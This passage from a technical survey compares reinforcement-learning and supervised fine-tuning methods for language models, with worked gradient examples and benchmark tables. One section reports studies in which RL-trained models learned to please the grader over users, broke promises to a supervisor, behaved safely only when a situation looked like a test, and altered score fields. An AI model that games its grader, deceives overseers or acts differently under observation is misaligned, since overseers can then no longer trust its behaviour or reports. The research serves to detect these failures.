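| Unified, 5% added text | 25.0 | 47.0 | 32.7 | 58.5 |

The largest mixture scored highest on both benchmarks. In a similar test on questions from physics, history and other fields, the unified models also had higher final accuracy. Different training software could explain part of the gap between the unified and staged runs, because the programming test did not include a unified model without added text. The software difference would not explain why scores generally rose with the amount of added text.

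Both models are very small, and most runs used RL on only one task at a time. The larger model had standard pretraining, so only the 124-million-parameter experiments tested mixing from pretraining onwards. No single mixture gave the best accuracy, coverage and retention, and Song and colleagues leave open how to choose one for a larger model.

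## What was gained over supervised fine-tuning, and why

Adding rewards to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually raises accuracy by a few points when the supervised baseline is good. The gain has three possible causes. The model trains on its own answers instead of someone else's, it learns from wrong answers as well as correct ones, and it may give more weight to hard questions. Most published comparisons change at least two of these at once.

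### Gains over a good baseline

A fair baseline gets the same questions, outside help and amount of tuning as the method it is compared with. No comparison meets all these conditions, but the ones in the table come close.

| Comparison | Supervised baseline (%) | With rewards or wrong answers (%) | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Chat on GSM8K: SFT on correct solutions, or DPO with an SFT term | 65.2 | 73.1 | Only the use of wrong solutions |
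| DeepSeekMath on MATH: SFT, then GRPO | 46.8 | 51.7 | More training, and a reward model |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six benchmarks: corrected SFT, then RL | 52.2 | 57.0 | More training, and a verifier |
| Olmo 3 7B on ten benchmarks: SFT, then RL | 70.1 | 71.9 | More training, new prompts and verifiers |
| Qwen2.5-32B on six benchmarks: RFT, or NFT | 52.8 | 59.2 | Wrong answers and the prompt weight |

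These gains range from about 2 to 8 points. The third baseline was reported as 44.1% before Limozin and colleagues corrected the software errors, so a faulty baseline can inflate the apparent gain by as much as any of these methods adds. InstructGPT beat its SFT model by a large margin, but an unknown part of that margin comes from human rankings that SFT never used.

SFT can also outperform RL. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model with SFT on R1's solutions, the model scored almost 26 points higher on AIME than the same starting model trained with RL. RL's advantage over SFT depends mainly on whether demonstrations better than the model's own are already available.

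### The model's own answers

In the cleanest test of this cause, Swamy and colleagues kept the DPO loss and the human comparisons the same, and using fresh summaries from the policy added 10 to 12 points. In *DeepSeekMath*, RFT on new answers overtook RFT on old ones only after the policy had moved away from the SFT model. Chaudhry closed 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap between RFT and GRPO by sampling new answers in three rounds instead of one.

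Training on the model's own correct answers also gave RFT about 80% of NFT's improvement at 32 billion parameters. Given these results, fresh answers are probably the largest of the three causes, at least for models that can already solve a fair share of their training questions.

### Why wrong answers should add nothing on average

For one question with pass rate $p$, write $s^+$ for the average log-likelihood gradient of the model's correct answers and $s^-$ for that of its wrong ones. Over all the answers that the model itself writes, these gradients average to zero:

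$$p\,s^+ + (1-p)\,s^- = 0.$$

RFT raises the probability of correct answers and doesn't train on wrong ones, so its average update is $p\,s^+$, which is the gradient of the pass rate. A method that only lowered the probability of wrong answers would have an average update of $-(1-p)\,s^-$. The equation above shows that these updates are equal. Probabilities sum to 1, so lowering the total probability of wrong answers raises that of correct answers by the same amount.

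More generally, subtracting a baseline $b$ gives correct answers a weight of $1-b$ and wrong ones a weight of $-b$. The average update is

$$(1-b)\,p\,s^+ - b\,(1-p)\,s^- = p\,s^+ = \nabla_\theta\, p$$

whatever the value of $b$. RFT has $b = 0$, training on wrong answers alone has $b = 1$, and Dr. GRPO has $b = p$. For a single update on fresh answers, with rewards of 0 and 1, all three go in the same direction on average and by the same amount.

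The choice of baseline affects how noisy the gradient estimate is. If every answer's gradient has the same length, the average squared size of one answer's contribution is proportional to $p(1-b)^2 + (1-p)b^2$, which is smallest when the baseline $b$ equals the pass rate $p$.

| Pass rate | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only | Both, with the pass rate as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
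| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

In the maths example, where two of eight answers are correct, including the wrong answers reduces this figure by a quarter. On a question with a pass rate of 0.9, the reduction is nine tenths.

The noise in RFT on easy questions can do lasting damage. If all eight sampled answers are correct, RFT makes all eight more likely, although the model has nothing left to learn from the question. Good solutions that the model happened not to write lose probability, so it is less likely to write them in the next round. Over thousands of steps, these chance losses can narrow the range of answers, which would fit the fall in entropy that Chen and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues both saw when they trained on correct answers alone.

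Training on wrong answers alone has the opposite problem. On a question the model almost never solves, the average update is close to zero and the noise is largest. Xiong and colleagues found this kind of harm when REINFORCE gave every wrong answer a reward of −1.

### Why NFT still beat RFT

The difference in prompt weights between the two methods is a weak explanation for NFT's lead, because on average both began each batch with the same emphasis on every question. With a prompt weight $\omega$, NFT's average first update is $\omega/(1-p)$ times the gradient of the pass rate $p$. Chen and colleagues used $\omega = 1-p$ for NFT, which makes this factor 1. RFT with a constant weight of 1 also has a factor of 1.

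Reusing a batch for several updates is another possible explanation. The equality holds only while the model being trained is still the one that wrote the answers, and NFT took 16 steps per batch. In the maths example, both methods start with an average push of 0.19 on the log-odds of a correct answer. If the pass rate rises to 0.4 before the model samples again, the push drops to 0.15 for RFT and 0.17 for NFT. NFT's drops less because wrong answers supply a growing share of it. But a model seldom changes that much in 16 small steps, and a higher learning rate for RFT could make up some of the difference.

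Finite sampling is the best remaining explanation. With 16 answers per question, the averages in the equations are only rough estimates, and RFT's are rougher. If this noise is the cause, RFT should also fall behind late in training, when pass rates are high, and that is when Xiong and colleagues saw GRPO overtake RAFT++. Giving RFT many more samples per question would test this directly, and should close much of the gap if noise is the cause.

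None of this applies to DPO on a fixed dataset, where the answers don't come from the current policy. The gradients don't average to zero, and rejected answers can change the direction of the update as well as its noise.

### Training on wrong answers alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) split the RL update for maths questions into a part that makes correct answers more likely and a part that makes wrong answers less likely, and trained models on each part separately. Training only against wrong answers often matched or beat PPO and GRPO, and it improved pass@$k$ for both small and large $k$. Training only towards correct answers improved single-answer accuracy but reduced pass@$k$ at large $k$.

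The softmax explains much of the difference. Suppose the model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 at some position. The table compares one large step down on the first token, which led to a wrong answer, with one equally large step up on the second, which led to a correct one.

| Token | Before | After lowering the first | After raising the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
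| Second | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Third | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Lowering the probability of the first token raises the probabilities of all the others, roughly in proportion to their existing values. Raising the probability of the second lowers those of the third and fourth, even if one of them also leads to a correct answer. Negative training therefore relies on the probabilities the model already assigns, and it can work only if the next most likely tokens are reasonable.

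Penalising wrong answers stays safe for longer when the model samples fresh answers during training. Once a wrong answer has become rare, the model stops writing it, so training stops penalising it. With a fixed dataset, training would keep penalising the same text without limit, as it did when unlikelihood training failed in the first DPO experiments.

### Probing the two halves of an update

A single step on a few tokens is a poor guide to a whole training run in which positive and negative updates interact. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* tracks the two separately over the course of training. Its method, endpoint probing, first records how the finished model answers a set of held-out prompts. These answers are the endpoints. It then goes back to earlier checkpoints and calculates whether an update at that moment would have moved the model towards them.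 The score is

$$\delta = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the SFT loss on the endpoints. A positive score means that a step which lowers the training loss also makes the endpoints more likely. Because gradients add up, the positive and negative parts of a loss each get their own score. The scores closely matched the actual effect of single steps.

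The first test used a method that makes a model forget chosen facts by training only on unwanted answers. Its scores stayed positive throughout, so negative updates alone moved the model in a consistent direction. This fits the finding of Zhu and colleagues.

In DPO, the effects of the chosen and rejected answers depended on the prompts. On held-out prompts from the training dataset, the chosen answers moved the model towards its endpoints, and the rejected answers had no clear effect of that kind. On prompts from a different dataset of requests for help, the chosen answers moved the model towards its endpoints early in training, and the rejected answers did so later. In each phase, the other set of answers pushed the model in the opposite direction. This opposing push was useful, because removing it lowered the model's win rate in both phases.

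In PPO and GRPO, the updates for good answers moved the model towards the endpoints throughout, but the updates for bad answers mostly cancelled that movement. The combined update was still substantial, but nearly at right angles to the direction of the endpoints. The study takes this as a sign that negative updates keep the policy exploring.

This doesn't contradict the equality between raising correct answers and lowering wrong ones, because that equality requires rewards of 0 or 1, and the PPO runs used graded scores from a reward model. With three or more reward levels, lowering the worst answers also raises the middling ones, so the two halves need not be equal. The endpoints are also only what the final model happened to write, and moving away from them could be either useful exploration or wasted effort.

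The study then changed the balance over time. For DPO, it gradually shifted weight from the chosen to the rejected answers, and for PPO and GRPO it weakened or strengthened the negative part. All the adjusted versions scored higher than the originals in tests on chat, mathematics and tool use. The DPO result is odd because the schedule starts with little or no weight on rejected answers, and removing them early had done harm. The schedule also doubles the initial weight on chosen answers, which may explain the improvement.

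### Weighting by difficulty

A loss can unintentionally give more weight to hard or easy questions. NFT with a constant prompt weight multiplies each question's gradient by $1/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate, so a question with a pass rate of 0.9 counts 7.5 times as much as one with a pass rate of 0.25. Chen and colleagues tested three settings, and this one performed worst.

Other tests, such as those of GRPO's division by the standard deviation, also show that difficulty weights have a modest effect on accuracy once the loss no longer overweights easy questions. The weights affect coverage more, as the MaxRL experiments showed.

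Weighting matters most when correct answers are very rare, as in the TailRL maze task. But it doesn't help with questions the model never answers correctly, and for those a demonstration is still the most reliable way to make progress.

### Performance on changed tasks

The navigation experiment in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) is the best-known evidence that RL generalises better than SFT. The paper also includes a card game in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. RL raised accuracy under the changed rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, and SFT lowered it to 3.4%. The RL runs started from a model that had already gone through some SFT, because without it the model did not follow the required format well enough to learn. The experiment therefore compares ways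 to continue training after a first round of SFT.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* explains such results by proposing that RL teaches a model reusable steps that it can combine in new ways, whereas SFT often ties the model to the sequences in the demonstrations.

A simpler explanation is that the model could fit the demonstrations without using the rule. If face cards count as 10 in every example, a model can ignore the instruction and still match every answer. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the same card game and a puzzle about pushing boxes. When the instructions in the training data varied, models trained with SFT handled new instructions well. Demonstrations with step-by-step reasoning helped on harder versions of the tasks, and the two changes together matched or beat RL.

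Another possible remedy is to change the loss. Jiang and colleagues describe dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies the loss on each demonstrated token by the probability the model assigns to that token. GFT does the same, but only for tokens whose probability is below a threshold. A related method, importance-weighted SFT, treats ordinary SFT on selected data as a loose lower bound on an RL objective and uses weights to tighten the bound.

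These replies weaken the claim that SFT can only memorise. RL still has a practical advantage, because it transferred better from the same narrow set of prompts, and developers often don't know which variations a dataset should include.

### Forgetting

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that models trained with RL kept more of their earlier abilities than models trained with SFT to the same accuracy on a new task. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models, measured on prompts from the new task.

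The maths example shows that perfectly accurate models can differ greatly in this distance. Suppose the original model has a pass rate of 0.25. The closest policy that always answers correctly keeps the original model's correct answers in their original proportions and drops the wrong ones. Its divergence from the original is $\log(1/0.25)$, or about 1.4. A policy that always wrote one particular textbook solution would be just as accurate, but if the original model gave that solution a log-likelihood of −52.7, the divergence would be 52.7. RL reweights the model's own answers, so it tends to end near the first of these policies, whereas SFT moves the model towards its demonstrations, however unlikely they were under the original model.

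By this argument, SFT should cause little forgetting if its demonstrations are close to the model's own distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed this with a small image classifier, for which they could calculate the correct labels closest to that distribution. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. They also tested whether RL reduces forgetting because it trains on fresh answers from the model or because it penalizes wrong ones. An RL method that ignored wrong answers moved the model about as little as GRPO did, while a method that learned from wrong answers in a fixed dataset behaved more like SFT. The reduced forgetting therefore comes from the fresh answers, not the penalty.

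*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models. Neither the KL penalty nor the way of computing advantages accounted for the difference. SFT also forgot less when the model generated new training answers at the start of each epoch, which takes much less compute than sampling before every step. *The Path Not Taken* looks for the cause in the weights and argues that SFT changes the directions in which a network's weight matrices act most strongly, while RL with verifiers mostly leaves these directions alone.

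RL does not always preserve old abilities. In InstructGPT, PPO without the likelihood term scored far below the SFT model on SQuADv2. This is still consistent with the link between forgetting and distance, since a learned reward model can move a policy far from its starting point. RL protects old abilities only as long as the reward lets the policy stay close to that point.

### Learning to please the grader

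RL can also teach a model to aim at whatever the grader rewards instead of what its users or developers want. This is hard to detect because both aims produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency reward-seeking and measures it by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

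They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. Both copies then wrote code. If the first copy used more comprehensions than the second, the model was following the grader's preference rather than the users'.

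The documents need to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and the users'. In early trials they covered only one party's taste, and models assumed that everyone else shared it. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would not work well either, because capable models may recognise that they are being tested.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues used SFT to train three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases. It failed for the user-pleasing version on three of four evaluations, where the result leaned slightly towards the grader, possibly because the original model already leaned that way.

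They then applied it to four checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The model's choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The growth was clear on short Python tasks and much less certain on two other kinds of task.

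A second experiment tested the model's honesty by requiring it to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then making that tool the only way to finish its task. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership demanded honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finished tasks (%) | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty (%) | Ratio of the odds |
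|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40 | 24 | 2 |
| Late in RL | 87 | 9 | 68 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended almost entirely on what behavior it predicted the grader would reward. A test about falsifying official reports gave a similar result.

Models trained to cheat on tests were also more sensitive to the grader. In the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average shift towards the option the grader favoured rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

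Højmark and colleagues checked whether later checkpoints had simply learned the documents better or recalled them more often during longer reasoning. None of these or the other explanations they tested accounted for the results. But the study compares early RL with late RL, not RL with SFT, and the grader-pleasing version of gpt-oss-120b learned that behavior through SFT. The o3 result also comes from a single run.

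In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) made a first attempt to repeat the result elsewhere. It applied the method to Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RL and did not find the effect. One possible reason is that o3 had gone through more RL on a wider range of tasks. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which a habit that works for one task loses its value on the next, while working out what the grader rewards helps on every task. In that model, reward-seeking can outcompete such habits even if it starts out very rare, provided the training tasks are diverse enough.

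Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns such arguments into measurable quantities. Its framework, trait selection decomposition, describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. It aims to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common so that developers can address them.

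RL can teach other bad habits. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* used four controlled environments in which models learned shortcuts such as behaving safely only when a situation resembled a test, overstating their confidence, or altering a score field they could reach. Some shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove. In some cases the ordinary performance score held steady or rose as the shortcut became more common, so comparing the accuracy of SFT and RL would not have revealed it.

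## How far each method relies on absolute rewards

Given the same scores, plain policy gradient uses the score itself, GRPO uses how far the score is above or below the group's average, and DPO uses only which of two answers scored higher. This affects what kind of feedback a method can learn from and how it behaves when every answer to a question is good or every answer is bad.

### Four tests

Each test changes the rewards for the eight answers to the maths question, where the two correct answers normally get 1 and the six wrong ones get 0. The first test adds 10 to every reward, and the second multiplies every reward by 10. The third changes the gaps between rewards but keeps their order. This requires at least three reward levels, so the example for this test changes rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 to 1, 0.9 and 0. The fourth test gives all the answers the same reward.

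| Method | Add 10 | Multiply by 10 | New gaps, same order | Equal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | Pushes all answers up; the extra push cancels on average | Step is 10 times as large | Weights change | Pushes all answers equally; cancels on average |
| Reward with a KL penalty (optimum) | No change | Same as dividing $\beta$ by 10 | Optimum changes | Optimum is the reference model |
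| DPO, higher score wins each pair | No change | No change | No change | No pairs to train on |
| RFT with a cut-off of 0.5 | Keeps all eight answers | No change for rewards of 0 and 1 | Changes if a score crosses the cut-off | Keeps all or none |
| RAFT (keeps the best answer) | No change | No change | No change | Keeps an arbitrary answer |
| GRPO | No change | No change | Weights change | No update |
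| Dr. GRPO | No change | Weights are 10 times as large | Weights change | No update |
| MaxRL | Weight on a correct answer falls from 3 to 0.07 | No change | Weights change | No update |
| NFT | Undefined outside 0 to 1 | Undefined outside 0 to 1 | Weights change | No update |

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ before normalizing, so a constant added to every reward cancels out, but scaling the rewards changes the policy. Replacing a reward model with one whose scores spread more widely therefore requires adjusting $\beta$.

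The DPO row assumes that a program labels the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. People are less consistent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they choose an answer that is 1 point better 73% of the time, and one that is 10 points better almost always. If many people judge similar pairs, how often they agree reflects the size of the score gap.

RFT needs a cut-off to decide which answers to train on. A verifier provides one because a score of 1 means the answer is correct. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so a developer has to pick a threshold or keep the top-ranked answer, as RAFT does.

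### Tiny differences in GRPO

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a tiny difference in quality can produce the same advantages as a large one. Suppose four answers have rewards of 0.501, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.499. The standard deviation is about 0.0007, and the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give the same advantages. Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, gives the best answer an advantage of 0.001 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

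If a learned reward model gives eight equally good answers slightly different scores because of noise, GRPO trains on that noise as strongly as on real differences in quality, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. A verifier that marks answers 0 or 1 cannot cause this problem, since equally good answers get identical marks and produce no update. The division is useful when one reward model's scores span a much narrower range than another's, because it puts both on the same scale.

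GRPO still uses more than the order of the rewards. In the third test, the middle answer's advantage rises from 0 to 0.59 when its reward goes from 0.5 to 0.9. The size of the gaps between rewards stops mattering only in a group of two or when the rewards take just two values.

### Graded scores in NFT

NFT matches GRPO only when the rewards are 0 or 1. For a graded reward $r$ between 0 and 1, Chen and colleagues interpret the number as the probability that the answer counts as correct, and the average reward $q$ takes the place of the pass rate. Differentiating the loss just after sampling, with the prompt weight that matches GRPO, gives each answer a weight of

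$$\frac{r - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

The denominator is the standard deviation the rewards would have if each were 0 or 1. Graded rewards with the same average are less spread out, so GRPO divides by a smaller number than NFT does. The table shows the weights when the two correct answers keep a reward of 1 and the six wrong ones get partial credit.

| Reward of each wrong answer | Average reward | GRPO (correct, wrong) | NFT (correct, wrong) |
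|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.73, −0.58 | 1.73, −0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.73, −0.58 | 0.77, −0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 1.73, −0.58 | 0.28, −0.09 |

NFT's weights shrink as the wrong answers get closer to correct, while GRPO's stay the same. With the prompt weight from the main NFT experiments, $\omega = 1-q$, the formula for NFT's weights reduces to $r - q$, which is Dr. GRPO's weight. NFT therefore matches Dr. GRPO on the first step for graded rewards as well.

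The target of training also depends on the absolute level of the rewards. Without the clip value, NFT's loss is lowest when each answer's likelihood ratio equals $r/q$. If wrong answers score 0, their target ratio is 0 and the pass rate should rise to 1. If they score 0.5 and the pass rate starts at 0.25, the target ratio is 0.8 for a wrong answer and 1.6 for a correct one, which raises the pass rate only to 0.4. Further rounds would raise it more, but the target change in each round would still be smaller than with 0-or-1 rewards.

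Most scores for images have no natural range, so DiffusionNFT first converts them. Zheng and colleagues subtract the average raw score for the prompt, divide by a normalising factor $Z$, and map the result to a number between 0 and 1:

$$r = \frac12 + \frac12\, \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{raw}} - \text{mean}(r_{\text{raw}})}{Z},\, -1,\, 1\right).$$

DiffusionNFT suggests setting $Z$ to the standard deviation of the scores across all prompts. The conversion then removes the effect of adding a constant to every score or changing their overall scale, but a prompt whose images all score about the same still produces a weak signal. With $Z = 0.3$, the four nearly equal rewards above become 0.502, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.498, so DiffusionNFT barely updates where GRPO would take a full step. The clipping loses some detail at the extremes, because every image more than $Z$ above the average gets a 1.

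In *MotionEdit*, Wan, Ke and colleagues (2025) used the same conversion to train models that change how people and objects in a picture move. Their raw score measures how closely the edited movement matches the real one. They say they converted the raw rewards because these differ in scale.

### IPO and near-certain preferences

Comparisons don't measure how good an answer is in absolute terms, and DPO can also misrepresent how strong a preference is. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that under the Bradley–Terry model, both RLHF and DPO maximise the log-odds that the model's answer wins a comparison, minus the KL penalty. Raising the chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, and raising it from 99% to 99.3% adds about as much, although few people would consider the two improvements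 equal.

If everyone prefers the first of two answers, the log-odds are infinite. The optimal policy then gives the second answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy. In a small dataset, the labels for a pair are likely to be unanimous even when opinion is divided. A single label is always unanimous, and if 80% of people prefer one answer, three random labels will all agree 52% of the time.

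Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF overfits less than DPO in practice because its reward model never fits an infinite gap between two responses' scores. Regularisation keeps the scores finite, so the KL penalty can still counter them. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability of winning itself, which cannot exceed 1. An answer's log-ratio is its log-likelihood under the policy minus its log-likelihood under the reference model. With $h_w$ and $h_l$ for the log-ratios of the chosen and the rejected answer, the loss for a pair is

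$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h_w - h_l - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the target for the gap between the two log-ratios is 5. Training stops widening the gap once the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's is about 148 times its value under the reference model. At that gap, DPO's weight has only fallen from $0.5\beta$ to $0.38\beta$, so DPO keeps widening it.

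*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that IPO exaggerates slight preferences and understates strong ones because it gives every pair the same target. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the target may be too small to correct a bad starting point. If the reference model makes the rejected answer 3,000 times as likely as the chosen one, a target gap of 5 between their log-ratios still leaves it about 20 times as likely. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO limits the ratio between the two answers but not the policy's distance from the reference model. Log-ratios of −2 for the chosen answer and −7 for the rejected one meet a target of 5 exactly, even though the chosen answer has lost 86% of its probability.

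### Pairs of equally good answers

DPO has no label for a tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, start from the ideal DPO policy. If a share $g$ of people prefer the first answer, that policy multiplies the ratio between the two answers' probabilities by

$$\left(\frac{g}{1-g}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

For a tie, $g = 0.5$ and the factor is 1, so the ratio should stay the same as under the reference model. For $g = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about a million, so DPO can respond very strongly to an ordinary majority.

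In a translation experiment on ties, researchers sampled 32 translations of each sentence. They paired the best with the worst as a clear preference, and the two with the closest scores as a tie, in which the slightly better one still counted as the winner. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO kept the model closer to the reference model, but made its translations worse at nearly every distance from that model. Two variants of DPO with an explicit "tie" label avoided this drop in quality by pushing the implicit reward gap of a tied pair towards zero.

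A tie label still leaves out the level. Two excellent answers and two useless ones get the same label and the same update.

### KTO: one label per answer

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a label for each answer, such as a user's thumbs up or thumbs down, rather than pairs of answers. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) takes the form of its loss from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point.

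Write $h$ for an answer's log-ratio, $\log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, and $z_0$ for the reference point. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(h - z_0))\big] & \text{for a good answer,} \\[4pt] \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - h))\big] & \text{for a bad one.} \end{cases}$$

In theory, $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the model from the reference model. Sampling enough answers to measure it would be slow, so the program pairs each prompt with another prompt's answer from the same batch. It then averages the log-ratios of the model's probabilities to the reference model's for these pairs, and replaces a negative average with 0. If the model makes all text of a certain kind more likely, $z_0$ rises too and the loss doesn't improve.

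The settings $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ control the weights of good and bad answers, respectively. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good answers 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With two correct answers, six wrong ones and $\lambda_U = 1$, the lower end of that range is $\lambda_D = 3$. The first update then weights each correct answer by $0.75\beta$ and each wrong one by $-0.25\beta$, the same three-to-one ratio as in DPO and GRPO.

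KTO's later updates differ from DPO's. When $\lambda_D = 1$, KTO gives a good answer with $\beta(h - z_0) = -3$ a weight of only $0.05\beta$, whereas DPO gives a weight of $0.95\beta$ to a pair that it misranks by the same amount. KTO therefore largely ignores answers whose labels contradict the current model, which protects it from wrong labels but may also make it skip correct answers that are hard to learn.

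The next table shows results for a version of Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback, a set of prompts with rated answers. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K (%) | BBH (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 39.0 | 46.3 | 30.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 30.1 |
| SFT, then KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| SFT, then KTO with one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 30.7 |

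KTO did better than DPO even with half the data and no pairs. But the labels in these experiments came from comparisons. The winner of each pair was labeled good and the loser bad, so a good answer that lost to a better one was labeled bad. The results show that DPO's pairing isn't necessary, but they provide little evidence about the value of absolute feedback, because converting the dataset this way discarded it.

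Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved that comparisons cannot determine the absolute rewards that KTO's theory depends on. Suppose two answers have true rewards of 1 and 0, with a reference point of 0 and $\beta = 1$. Their values are $\sigma(1) = 0.73$ and $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. If both rewards rise by 2, the values become 0.95 and 0.88, so both answers now count as clear gains. The shift changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal RLHF policy.

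### NCA: a target for each answer

*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) extends DPO to any number of scored answers. It presents two methods, InfoNCA and NCA, which start from the same rewards but differ in whether the loss compares answers with each other. Some of the same researchers later developed NFT.

Both turn the $K$ rewards for a prompt into weights that sum to 1, with a setting $\alpha$ that controls how strongly the weights favour the best answers:

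$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}.$$

InfoNCA treats one of the $K$ answers as a sample from the optimal policy and the others as samples from the reference model, and trains the model to identify which one came from the optimal policy. The weights are each answer's correct probability of being that sample under this setup, and a softmax over the implicit rewards gives the model's estimates of these probabilities. With two answers, as $\alpha$ approaches 0, all the weight goes to the better answer and the loss becomes DPO's.

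NCA considers one answer at a time and asks whether it came from the optimal policy or the reference model. With $\hat r_i$ for the implicit reward, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[ w_i \log \sigma(\hat r_i) + \frac1K \log \sigma(-\hat r_i)\right].$$

The first term pushes the implicit reward up and the second pushes it down, and they balance at $\hat r_i = \log(K w_i)$. In the maths example with $\alpha = 1$, the target is 0.64 for each correct answer and −0.36 for each wrong one. InfoNCA fixes only the gap of 1 between them, so implicit rewards of −2 for correct answers and −3 for wrong ones would fit equally well.

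This gives NCA some protection against likelihood displacement, DPO's tendency to make good answers less likely. On a single pair, DPO always pushes the chosen answer up as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. NCA's first step does the same, but if both answers then lose probability, so that the implicit reward is −0.2 for the chosen answer and −1.2 for the rejected one, NCA's upward push becomes 2.8 times as strong as its downward push.

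The absolute quantity in NCA is the likelihood. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the weights $w_i$ unchanged, so NCA, like GRPO, cannot distinguish four excellent answers from four bad ones.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had rated four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. MT-bench and AlpacaEval use a language model as the judge.

| Training of Mistral-7B | Answers per prompt | MT-bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval (%) |
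|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | 6.45 | 85.2 |
| KTO | 2 | 7.12 | 91.9 |
| IPO | 2 | 7.45 | 90.6 |
| DPO | 2 | 7.34 | 90.6 |
| DPO on all six pairs | 4 | 7.38 | 90.3 |
| NCA | 4 | 7.52 | 90.3 |
| InfoNCA | 4 | 7.63 | 92.4 |

InfoNCA, which sets only relative likelihoods, did best on both tests. The gain over DPO therefore probably came from using the ratings of all four answers, since training DPO on all six pairs of those answers did not produce the same gain. IPO's fixed target made little difference, and KTO did better than DPO on one test and worse on the other.

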